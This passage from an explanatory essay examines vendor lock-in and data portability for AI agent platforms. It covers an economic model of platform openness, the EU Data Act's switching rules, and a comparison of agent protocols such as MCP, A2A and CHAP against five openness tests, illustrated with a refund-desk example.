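| r′ × e | What the platform must now leave each developer on the existing investment |
| C′ | Extra cost of exporting records |
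| T′ | Extra business lost to rivals |
| v | Reliability of the evidence behind the records, from 0 to 1 |
| H′ | Extra harm from records that are false, outdated or misapplied, if nobody verifies them |

A platform gains from opening only if the value of the additional investment from developers is greater than the income it gives up plus the costs of letting records leave. If developers would invest about the same amount anyway, the platform is better off staying closed.

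Exporting an agent's record is useful only if another platform accepts it. A record of 5,000 correct refunds may be weak evidence about an agent that now runs on a different model. Xie therefore wants each claim to name the task, the agent's version, the test and the date, because a single score omits them all. Platforms can also reach a deadlock in which none builds an export function because no rival accepts imports, and none accepts imports because no rival exports. An agreement between platforms could resolve this.

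### Too closed or too open

A platform may allow less portability than is best for society, or more. When portability lets developers keep more of their income or lets a rival win customers, the platform counts this as a loss, though for society most of it is only a transfer between businesses. This pushes platforms to be too closed. But a platform also ignores some harms to others, such as the expense of two companies running duplicate systems or private data leaking during a transfer. If those harms are large enough, the platform is too open.

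In Xie's numerical example, the platform profits most when portability is 0.42, and the best level for society is higher. Each developer invests 0.20 units if nothing can leave the platform and 0.41 units at the platform's most profitable level. Xie chose the figures for illustration, so they don't estimate how open any real platform should be.

Xie's model is about developers, so applying it to a company that runs a refund desk is an inference. But the basic order of events is the same. The company connects its order database, trains its staff and collects two years of Alice's corrections, and then the vendor sets the price for the third year.

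The refund desk's situation differs from the model in two ways. First, the model assumes that the platform can't fix all its terms in advance, but a large customer can negotiate a price cap before it signs. In an extension where developers have some bargaining power, Xie finds that they still invest too little, but the gap shrinks. The second difference is worse for the refund desk, because platforms in the model gain from openness partly when one developer's agent makes other agents more useful, and Alice's corrections do nothing for the vendor's other customers. With G′ close to zero, the vendor has less reason to offer an exit voluntarily, so the company should ask for one before it signs, while vendors are still competing for its business.

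Xie also compares the right to leave with a promise about fees. The promise is better when the investment pays for itself over a short, known period, and the right to leave is better when nobody can predict what the platform will need to change. For the refund desk, a two-year price guarantee might cover the cost of the connectors, but it wouldn't help if the vendor withdrew the product.

### The case for a platform

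Lock-in can still be worth accepting. Suppose Foundry saves the company $200,000 in programming, and leaving later would cost $150,000. If the vendor raised its prices by more than about $150,000 in total, leaving would be cheaper. Even then, the company would be $50,000 ahead. If the saving were only $50,000, the same exit cost would be a serious risk.

A platform also gives the company one supplier to call when something goes wrong. Without one, if a payment fails somewhere between the agent, an MCP server and a separate approval program, three suppliers can blame each other. But that supplier's responsibility has limits. Microsoft doesn't test or verify the outside MCP servers that customers connect to Foundry and accepts no responsibility for their use, so a company whose payment service is one of those servers still has two suppliers to deal with.

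Another advantage of proprietary platforms is speed, because a vendor can release features without waiting for competitors to agree on a format. Hollan lists search, new links to company data, and real-time voice that works with existing agents without rewriting them, all from one product's November update. Microsoft also runs the agent loop and the sandbox, so a small company doesn't need staff who can maintain them.

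Outsiders cannot easily judge how well a platform's parts work together. Ali and colleagues report that a panel for a global bank scored ten platforms on nine abilities after live demonstrations. The scores for different abilities moved almost in step (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98, where the maximum is 1). Abilities such as memory and support for open protocols have little to do with each other, so a good presentation probably raised every score, which is known as a halo effect. A company should therefore test its own refund cases on a platform before it counts tested integration as a benefit.

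The same study suggests that a buyer can choose a proprietary platform without giving up open protocols. Microsoft scored highest for supporting MCP, A2A and other open standards, with 8.17 out of 10, and Google came second with 7.86. The halo effect makes the exact numbers doubtful, but both companies invest heavily in these protocols. Buyers want them because, as Ali and colleagues explain, a bank with dozens of agent projects can't practically build a custom connection for each platform.

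A small refund desk can sensibly combine a managed platform, tools connected through MCP, and a decision log in the company's own database. The log costs little compared with the rest, and it's the one part the company can't reconstruct later.

### When the supplier or the customer leaves

OpenAI's Assistants API let developers store an agent's instructions and conversations on OpenAI's servers. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut the API down on 26 August 2026 and directed developers to its newer Responses API. Developers could recreate the instructions in the new system, but OpenAI provided no automatic tool for moving stored conversations, so a company that needed them had to write code to copy them.

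A year is reasonable notice, and the newer interface could do more. Open protocols impose this kind of work too. Some programmers had to restructure their code for MCP's July 2026 revision. But a company that runs its own MCP server can keep using the old version for as long as its applications support it, whereas only OpenAI could keep the Assistants API running.

In the other case, the customer ended the relationship. The US Defense Department was using Anthropic's Claude models, including on classified networks. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court.

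The six-month deadline shows that the government didn't expect even a customer with enormous bargaining power to stop using a model overnight. The deadline was political, so it doesn't show how long a replacement takes. The dispute was about permitted uses, so a price guarantee wouldn't have helped either side. A company running a refund desk is unlikely to have the same dispute, but its supplier could also change the permitted uses, leave a country or go bankrupt. In each case the company would need its records and a tested alternative, whatever the contract said about fees.

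### The EU Data Act

The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, gives EU customers some legal help in switching between "data processing services", which broadly means cloud services. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers providers anywhere in the world that serve customers in the EU.

The contract must let the customer leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has up to 30 days to complete the switch and must help with it. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider can extend the period to at most seven months. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Providers may currently charge what the switch costs them, but from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it.

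The Act doesn't mention AI agents, but its definition covers shared computing resources that a customer can obtain on demand over a network. A cloud service such as Foundry very probably fits that definition, but an agent program that the company runs on its own servers doesn't. Some newer features may also fall outside the rules, because the Act exempts versions that a provider offers for a limited time for testing and evaluation.

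The old provider's duties to the customer depend on the type of service. For basic infrastructure, such as rented servers and storage, it must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new provider. The duties are weaker for other cloud services, which would include most agent platforms. The provider must offer open interfaces and follow EU-recognised standards for the type of service once they exist. Until then, it must export the customer's data in a common machine-readable format.

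Under the Data Act, exportable data includes what the customer put in and what its use of the service generated, but not the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. At the refund desk, that should cover the conversations, the agent's drafts and any approvals that the platform stored. It wouldn't cover the model or Microsoft's agent loop, and the Act doesn't require the next vendor to be able to interpret the files. The provider also can't export data it never had, so if the company's own code didn't record that Alice approved the $80, the export won't include her approval.

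## What makes a protocol open in practice

Storing Alice's decisions in an open protocol's format should make it easier for the refund company to change suppliers, provided the new supplier's software can read that format. The word "open" on a product page doesn't guarantee that it can, because vendors use the word both for standards that competitors govern together and for one company's publicly documented format.

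### Five tests

| Test | What can happen if a protocol fails it |
|---|---|
| Anyone can read the full text | The company has to ask its old supplier how to read its own records |
| Anyone can implement it without paying royalties | A rival supplier leaves it out, or adds the fee to its price |
| No single company controls changes | The owner changes the format to suit its own product |
| Anyone can run published conformance tests | Two suppliers both claim support, and the company discovers during the move that their systems disagree |
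| At least two independent teams have implemented it | The text has gaps that only its authors can fill |

The last test is the hardest to fake, because a team that builds from the text alone soon finds what it leaves out. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) requires at least two independent implementations that work together, as well as wide use, before it promotes a specification to Internet Standard, its highest level.

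The royalty test has to cover patents as well as copyright, because permission to copy a text doesn't include permission to use patents on the ideas in it. CHAP's specification is under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, which doesn't grant patent rights. Its code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants patent rights for that code. A supplier that wrote its own CHAP software from the specification would rely on a statement in AIODP's notice that CHAP is royalty-free for any developer. The risk is probably small, but a cautious supplier might want that promise in the specification's licence.

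### Six protocols in late 2026

PyPI's *Human-AI Collaboration Protocol (HCP)* describes a protocol in which an agent asks a person a question by specifying the type of answer it needs, such as a number in a range or a choice from a list. The person's program controls how the question is displayed, so Alice might get a slider in a browser and a typed prompt in a terminal.

| Protocol | Version | Owner | Licence | Known users |
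|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 2026-07-28 | Agentic AI Foundation; Anthropic started it | Apache 2.0 for new contributions, MIT for older ones | Claude, Microsoft Foundry, Cloudflare, Supabase |
| A2A | 1.0 | Agentic AI Foundation; Google started it | Apache 2.0 | Huawei and Tencent; Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it in their clouds |
| CHAP | 0.3, a public draft | Brightbeam AI | CC BY 4.0 for the text, Apache 2.0 for the code | None named |
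| Twilio's A2H | 1.0 | Twilio | "Open source", with no licence named at launch | None named |
| Okutomi's draft | 00, expires in February 2027 | Akira Okutomi, as an individual | IETF Trust terms, with Revised BSD for code in the text | None named |
| HCP | Protocol 1.0, Python package 0.1.3 | Its description names nobody | Its description names none | None named |

The five tests give these results:

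| Test | MCP | A2A | CHAP | Twilio's A2H | Okutomi's draft | HCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Royalty-free | Yes | Yes | Yes, by announcement | Unclear | Not guaranteed | Unclear |
| Shared control | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Conformance tests | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Independent implementations | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

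Only MCP and A2A pass the tests for shared control and independent implementations, and neither has a standard form for Alice's override. The protocols that deal most directly with people's decisions are the least established.

The user column needs some caution. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads of MCP's software kits quadrupled during the year, but automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so this doesn't show how many companies use MCP. The Linux Foundation counts more than 150 organisations behind A2A, but some may not run it. Named deployments are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how Celia, the built-in assistant on Huawei's phones, uses A2A to pass long tasks to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to let such assistants start messages and calls through A2A.

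A2A is marked "partly" because of the state of its tests. The project runs its Integration Testing Kit, which Ghumare calls "the closest thing to a conformance suite", against its own software. MCP has gone further. Model Context Protocol (2026) scores the project's software kits against conformance tests and ranks them in tiers. The kit for the Ruby programming language reached the top tier after passing every test for both scored versions of the specification.

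The IETF's rules don't guarantee that Okutomi's draft will be royalty-free, because they require contributors to disclose patents they know of but not to license them for free. The draft also defines no message format, so a conformance test would have little to check. Okutomi presents it as a discussion document, and failing these tests of openness isn't a fault at that stage.

### CHAP's conformance levels

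Shahid and colleagues defined two conformance levels in version 0.2 and planned a third:

| Level | What an implementation must have |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Core's messages, participants, tasks, evidence log and errors |
| Recommended | All of Minimal, the `review` and `modes` profiles, storage fit for production, monitoring and tested recovery |
| Full (planned) | Every method, work with A2A agents, an outside log, and success in the published tests against a second, independent implementation |

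Suppliers assess themselves, but they may claim a level only for methods they have implemented and tried against the published test cases.

The tests don't yet cover everything in the levels. In their description of version 0.3, Shahid and colleagues state that the test program covers Core and `review`. In version 0.2, those two parts accounted for 15 of the 39 methods, including two for setting up a workspace. The other 24 included the methods for Bob and Carol's vote and Alice's handoff to Dan. A supplier could therefore claim the Recommended level even though the test program doesn't cover `modes`. The earlier paper describes both of CHAP's implementations as passing the tests for all 39 methods, so a buyer should ask to see which methods the tests run.

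CHAP's authors wrote both implementations, one in TypeScript and one in Python. Another program sends both the same generated messages and checks that their responses and logs match. This should catch many programming mistakes, but not an assumption that the authors share and forgot to write down. For example, the `handoff` profile in version 0.2 doesn't make clear how Dan refuses a case. Two programmers at Brightbeam can settle that by talking to each other, but an outside team would have to guess and might guess differently.

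Shahid and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for a third implementation by an independent team. They also consider their first two implementations enough to meet the Full level's requirement for working together. That seems generous, since the implementations are required to be independent.

### Twilio's interest, and HCP's proof

Twilio sells messaging that an A2H gateway can use, so it could earn money from each approval request that reaches Alice through its service. A2H requests don't depend on a particular channel, and anyone may write a gateway that uses a competitor's messaging service. But Twilio decides what goes into the next version of the specification, and it has little commercial reason to make a rival's channels work as well as its own.

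A company can check this by connecting the published demonstration gateway to another messaging service and seeing how much it has to rewrite. Twilio has also said it may later submit A2H to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the OpenID Foundation or the Agentic AI Foundation. Giving one of them control over changes to the protocol would address most of this concern.

HCP has the opposite combination of strengths. The HCP paper proves results about the protocol's central contract in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A program that displays HCP's questions must let nothing invalid reach the agent, and it must let the person give every valid answer. If the agent asks for a credit between $0 and $100, a text box that accepts "a lot" fails the first requirement, and a menu that offers only $50 and $100 fails the second. The proof shows that an agent can't tell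 apart two programs that meet both requirements.

It doesn't show that any real program meets them, so HCP provides tests for that. The contract also doesn't settle whether the person moving the slider may approve $100. A company that adopted HCP would want to know who will fix it in three years, which no proof can establish.

### How an open specification can still bind

A protocol can pass all five tests and still leave a company dependent on its supplier, because the supplier can add private extensions to a public format. Suppose the refund company's help desk supports CHAP but stores what remains of Alice's monthly goodwill budget in a private field. If the company changes suppliers, the exported log is valid, but the new supplier's software ignores that field and the remaining amount is lost. MCP's July revision gave programs a standard place to list their extensions, which makes extensions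 easier to find but doesn't make other suppliers support them. Before signing a contract, the company could ask the supplier to run a refund with every private extension switched off.

Optional parts of a protocol cause a similar problem, even without private additions. Two help desks can both truthfully claim to support CHAP when only one includes `deliberation`, which Bob and Carol need for their vote. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of supported profiles and methods.

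A dominant implementation can matter more than the written specification. If almost everyone uses the same software library, other programs have to match its behaviour, including its mistakes. The library also affects how soon developers can use a new version of the protocol. A2A 1.0 came out in March 2026, but the project's JavaScript library didn't reach a stable 1.0 release until 22 July. Ghumare advises developers to plan around that gap, because the project now has libraries in six languages and they are released at different times.

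CHAP has already had this problem. In June, its TypeScript adapter for A2A used version 0.3 and its Python adapter used version 1.0, because each depended on the A2A library for its language. The two versions use different names for task states, so a program that looks for `working`, as in version 0.3, won't recognise `TASK_STATE_WORKING` in version 1.0. A2A's libraries include a compatibility mode for this, but a company that wrote its own parser had to change the parser.

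Upgrading can be safer than staying on an old version. Under version 0.3.4 of *chap-ag2*, a reviewer saw only the text of an agent's message. If the message consisted of a tool call, such as a payment, she saw nothing, but her approval still ran the call. Version 0.3.5 shows her the call and its values. The company has to adapt its code to get this fix, but the fix justifies the work.

### MCP's breaking change

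The Model Context Protocol (MCP) revision of 28 July 2026, the fifth version of the specification in under two years, is an example of a breaking change made under fairly good governance. The maintainers announced in advance that it would contain breaking changes and published a release candidate for developers to test.

Earlier versions began each connection with a handshake, in which the application and the server agreed on a version and could open a session. The new version removes both the handshake and the session. Each request now includes the protocol version and what the application can do, so any copy of the server can handle it.

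Suppose the payment service had used the session to remember which order Alice had open. Under the new version, the service must create its own identifier for that order, and the application must send it with every call. An application that still expects a session will fail unless its software library or the server also supports the old version. The new version also can't resume a broken stream of results, so the application must send the call again. This makes protection against a second payment more important.

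The new version also changed how applications get results from long-running tasks. Previously, an application could make a call that waited for the result. Tasks are now an optional extension, and the application checks on them from time to time. The old tasks were labelled experimental in Model Context Protocol, so developers who built on them had some warning.

To ease the change, the project defined a request that lets an application find out which versions a server supports, and a rule for reading results from older servers. Model Context Protocol reports that all four of the project's top-tier software kits at the time supported the new version on the day of release. It also acknowledges that moving to the new version takes work, especially for developers who relied on session identifiers.

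The same revision introduced a policy that a feature must stay for at least twelve months after the project marks it for removal. Before this policy, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, breaking changes "could arrive without warning". The policy already protects three older features, including one that lets a server use the application's language model. It did not protect sessions, which the project removed in the same revision.

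Everyone therefore still had to adapt, but the open process let developers see the change coming, argue about it and test it before it was final. Ghumare makes the same case for A2A's move to the foundation, arguing that because version 1.0 broke every parser written for 0.3, it helps to know where people will debate the next breaking change.

### The earlier attempt

Twenty years ago, large companies tried to standardise how people take part in automated processes. BPEL, then a leading language for describing a business process as a series of calls to web services, had no step for a person, so in 2005 IBM and SAP proposed an extension called BPEL4People. By 2007 Active Endpoints, Adobe, BEA and Oracle had joined them, and the six companies published two specifications. BPEL4People added human steps to BPEL, and WS-HumanTask defined the tasks themselves. The standards body OASIS took over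 the work in 2008 and published version 1.1 of both in 2010 as committee specifications, one stage below a full OASIS Standard.

This looked like a better start than CHAP has had. The text was public, competitors shared control, and the backers sold much of the software that companies used to run their processes.

Some products from Informatica, SAP, Progress, Red Hat and IBM use WS-HumanTask's roles or operations. But designers of business processes increasingly turned to BPMN 2.0, a notation released in 2011 that allows but doesn't require WS-HumanTask for tasks done by people. WS-HumanTask's close ties to BPEL and an older style of web service probably also limited its adoption as both became less popular.

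Conformance was a problem even for BPEL itself, a full OASIS Standard. In 2012, Simon Harrer, Jörg Lenhard and Guido Wirtz used automated tests to check five open-source engines against the BPEL specification. Support varied widely, and none implemented the whole standard correctly, so a process that followed the specification could run on one engine and fail on another. In 2013 they compared eight engines, three of them proprietary. The proprietary engines generally did better, but the best open-source engines matched them.

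These tests covered BPEL, not its extension for people, so they are only indirect evidence about WS-HumanTask. They are still a good argument for publishing tests early, because BPEL had been a standard for five years when three university researchers measured how closely those engines followed it. By then, companies had built processes around each engine's peculiarities.

WS-HumanTask's vocabulary has lasted better than its message format. Okutomi's draft reuses its ideas of assignment, ownership and delegation, but not the format. If the same happens to CHAP, other products might use its five review answers long after people stop sending CHAP messages. That would help people who design approval systems, but it wouldn't let the refund company move its records.

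### Competing drafts or an early standard

Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) saw no obvious need for further standards for communication between people and agents. Their Internet-Draft, *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, which has since expired, gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's agent for a lower loan rate. The agent needs a supervisor's approval, which it can request by email, phone or chat.

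They are right about the channel, but an email that says "fine, go ahead" doesn't show which rate the supervisor approved. Rosenberg and Jennings also helped write CHEQ, the earlier draft for confirming an agent's actions, so they evidently saw a use for some structure in the approval itself.

Yao and Liu (2026), of China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud, take the opposite view in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*. They argue that current protocols allow basic tool access and messaging between agents but lack the foundations for open use across the internet. They propose a layered framework to provide those foundations.

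Delaying a common format creates more conversion work as the number of separate formats grows. If ten suppliers each store overrides in their own way, moving records between them takes 45 converters, one for each pair. With a common format, ten are enough, one for each supplier. Meanwhile, companies keep adding records that only their own software can read.

Early standards can also lock in the wrong design. MCP's sessions seemed reasonable in 2024 but were gone by 2026. There is even less evidence about review. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, reviewers liked the what-if questions but accepted flawed drafts most often under that design. A standard that had required the questions because reviewers liked them would have spread the design with the worst result.

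Both arguments can be right about different parts of a protocol. Suppliers can record what a reviewer changed without knowing how to keep reviewers attentive, so they could agree on that record now and keep experimenting with the review screen. Competing drafts do little harm while they have few users, but they become hard to reconcile once companies have years of decisions in each format, which is a reason to settle the record's format first.

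### Signs of convergence

Some protocols have already consolidated. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and a year later A2A joined the foundation that hosts MCP.

The Agent Client Protocol for coding agents took its elicitation from MCP, including the two modes and three possible answers, but its designers deliberately changed some details. For example, an empty description of an application's abilities means that the application can show forms in MCP, but that it can't show anything in the Agent Client Protocol. An agent that connects the two must therefore translate the description rather than copy it.

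The Agent Client Protocol also kept a message that reports when a person has finished on a web page, which MCP removed in July. Small differences like these can cause failures when two products both claim to follow "MCP-style" elicitation. Two code editor companies, Zed and JetBrains, jointly govern the Agent Client Protocol. Its *Governance* document describes this as an interim step toward an independent foundation.

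MCP is also becoming a common way to use other protocols. CHAP, HCP and Twilio's A2H can all present their operations as MCP tools, so an agent that supports MCP can use any of the three. The protocols are converging more slowly on what an approval contains than on how to carry a request. To get an approval, the agent would call `human_authorize()` through A2H but open a review through CHAP, and the returned records would have different fields.

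### The standards bodies

The Agentic AI Foundation has the most momentum. AlgeriaTech reports that it grew from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250 about eight months later, and advises businesses to require support for MCP and A2A when they buy agent software. That is sensible for connections to tools and other agents, but it wouldn't protect the refund company's approval history, because none of the five projects the foundation described in August covers human review. The three besides MCP and A2A cover instructions for coding agents, a program for running agents, and control of the traffic between agents.

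The proposals from Okutomi, from Rosenberg and Jennings, and from Yao and Liu are all Internet-Drafts. Internet-Drafts carry no IETF endorsement and expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. A vendor that advertises support for "an IETF draft" may therefore be describing one person's work.

The W3C has a community group on protocols for AI agents, which anyone can join, but the group's reports aren't W3C standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols. NIST has also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise what they do. An agreed way to show that an agent is acting for Alice would be useful to any of the six protocols that survive.
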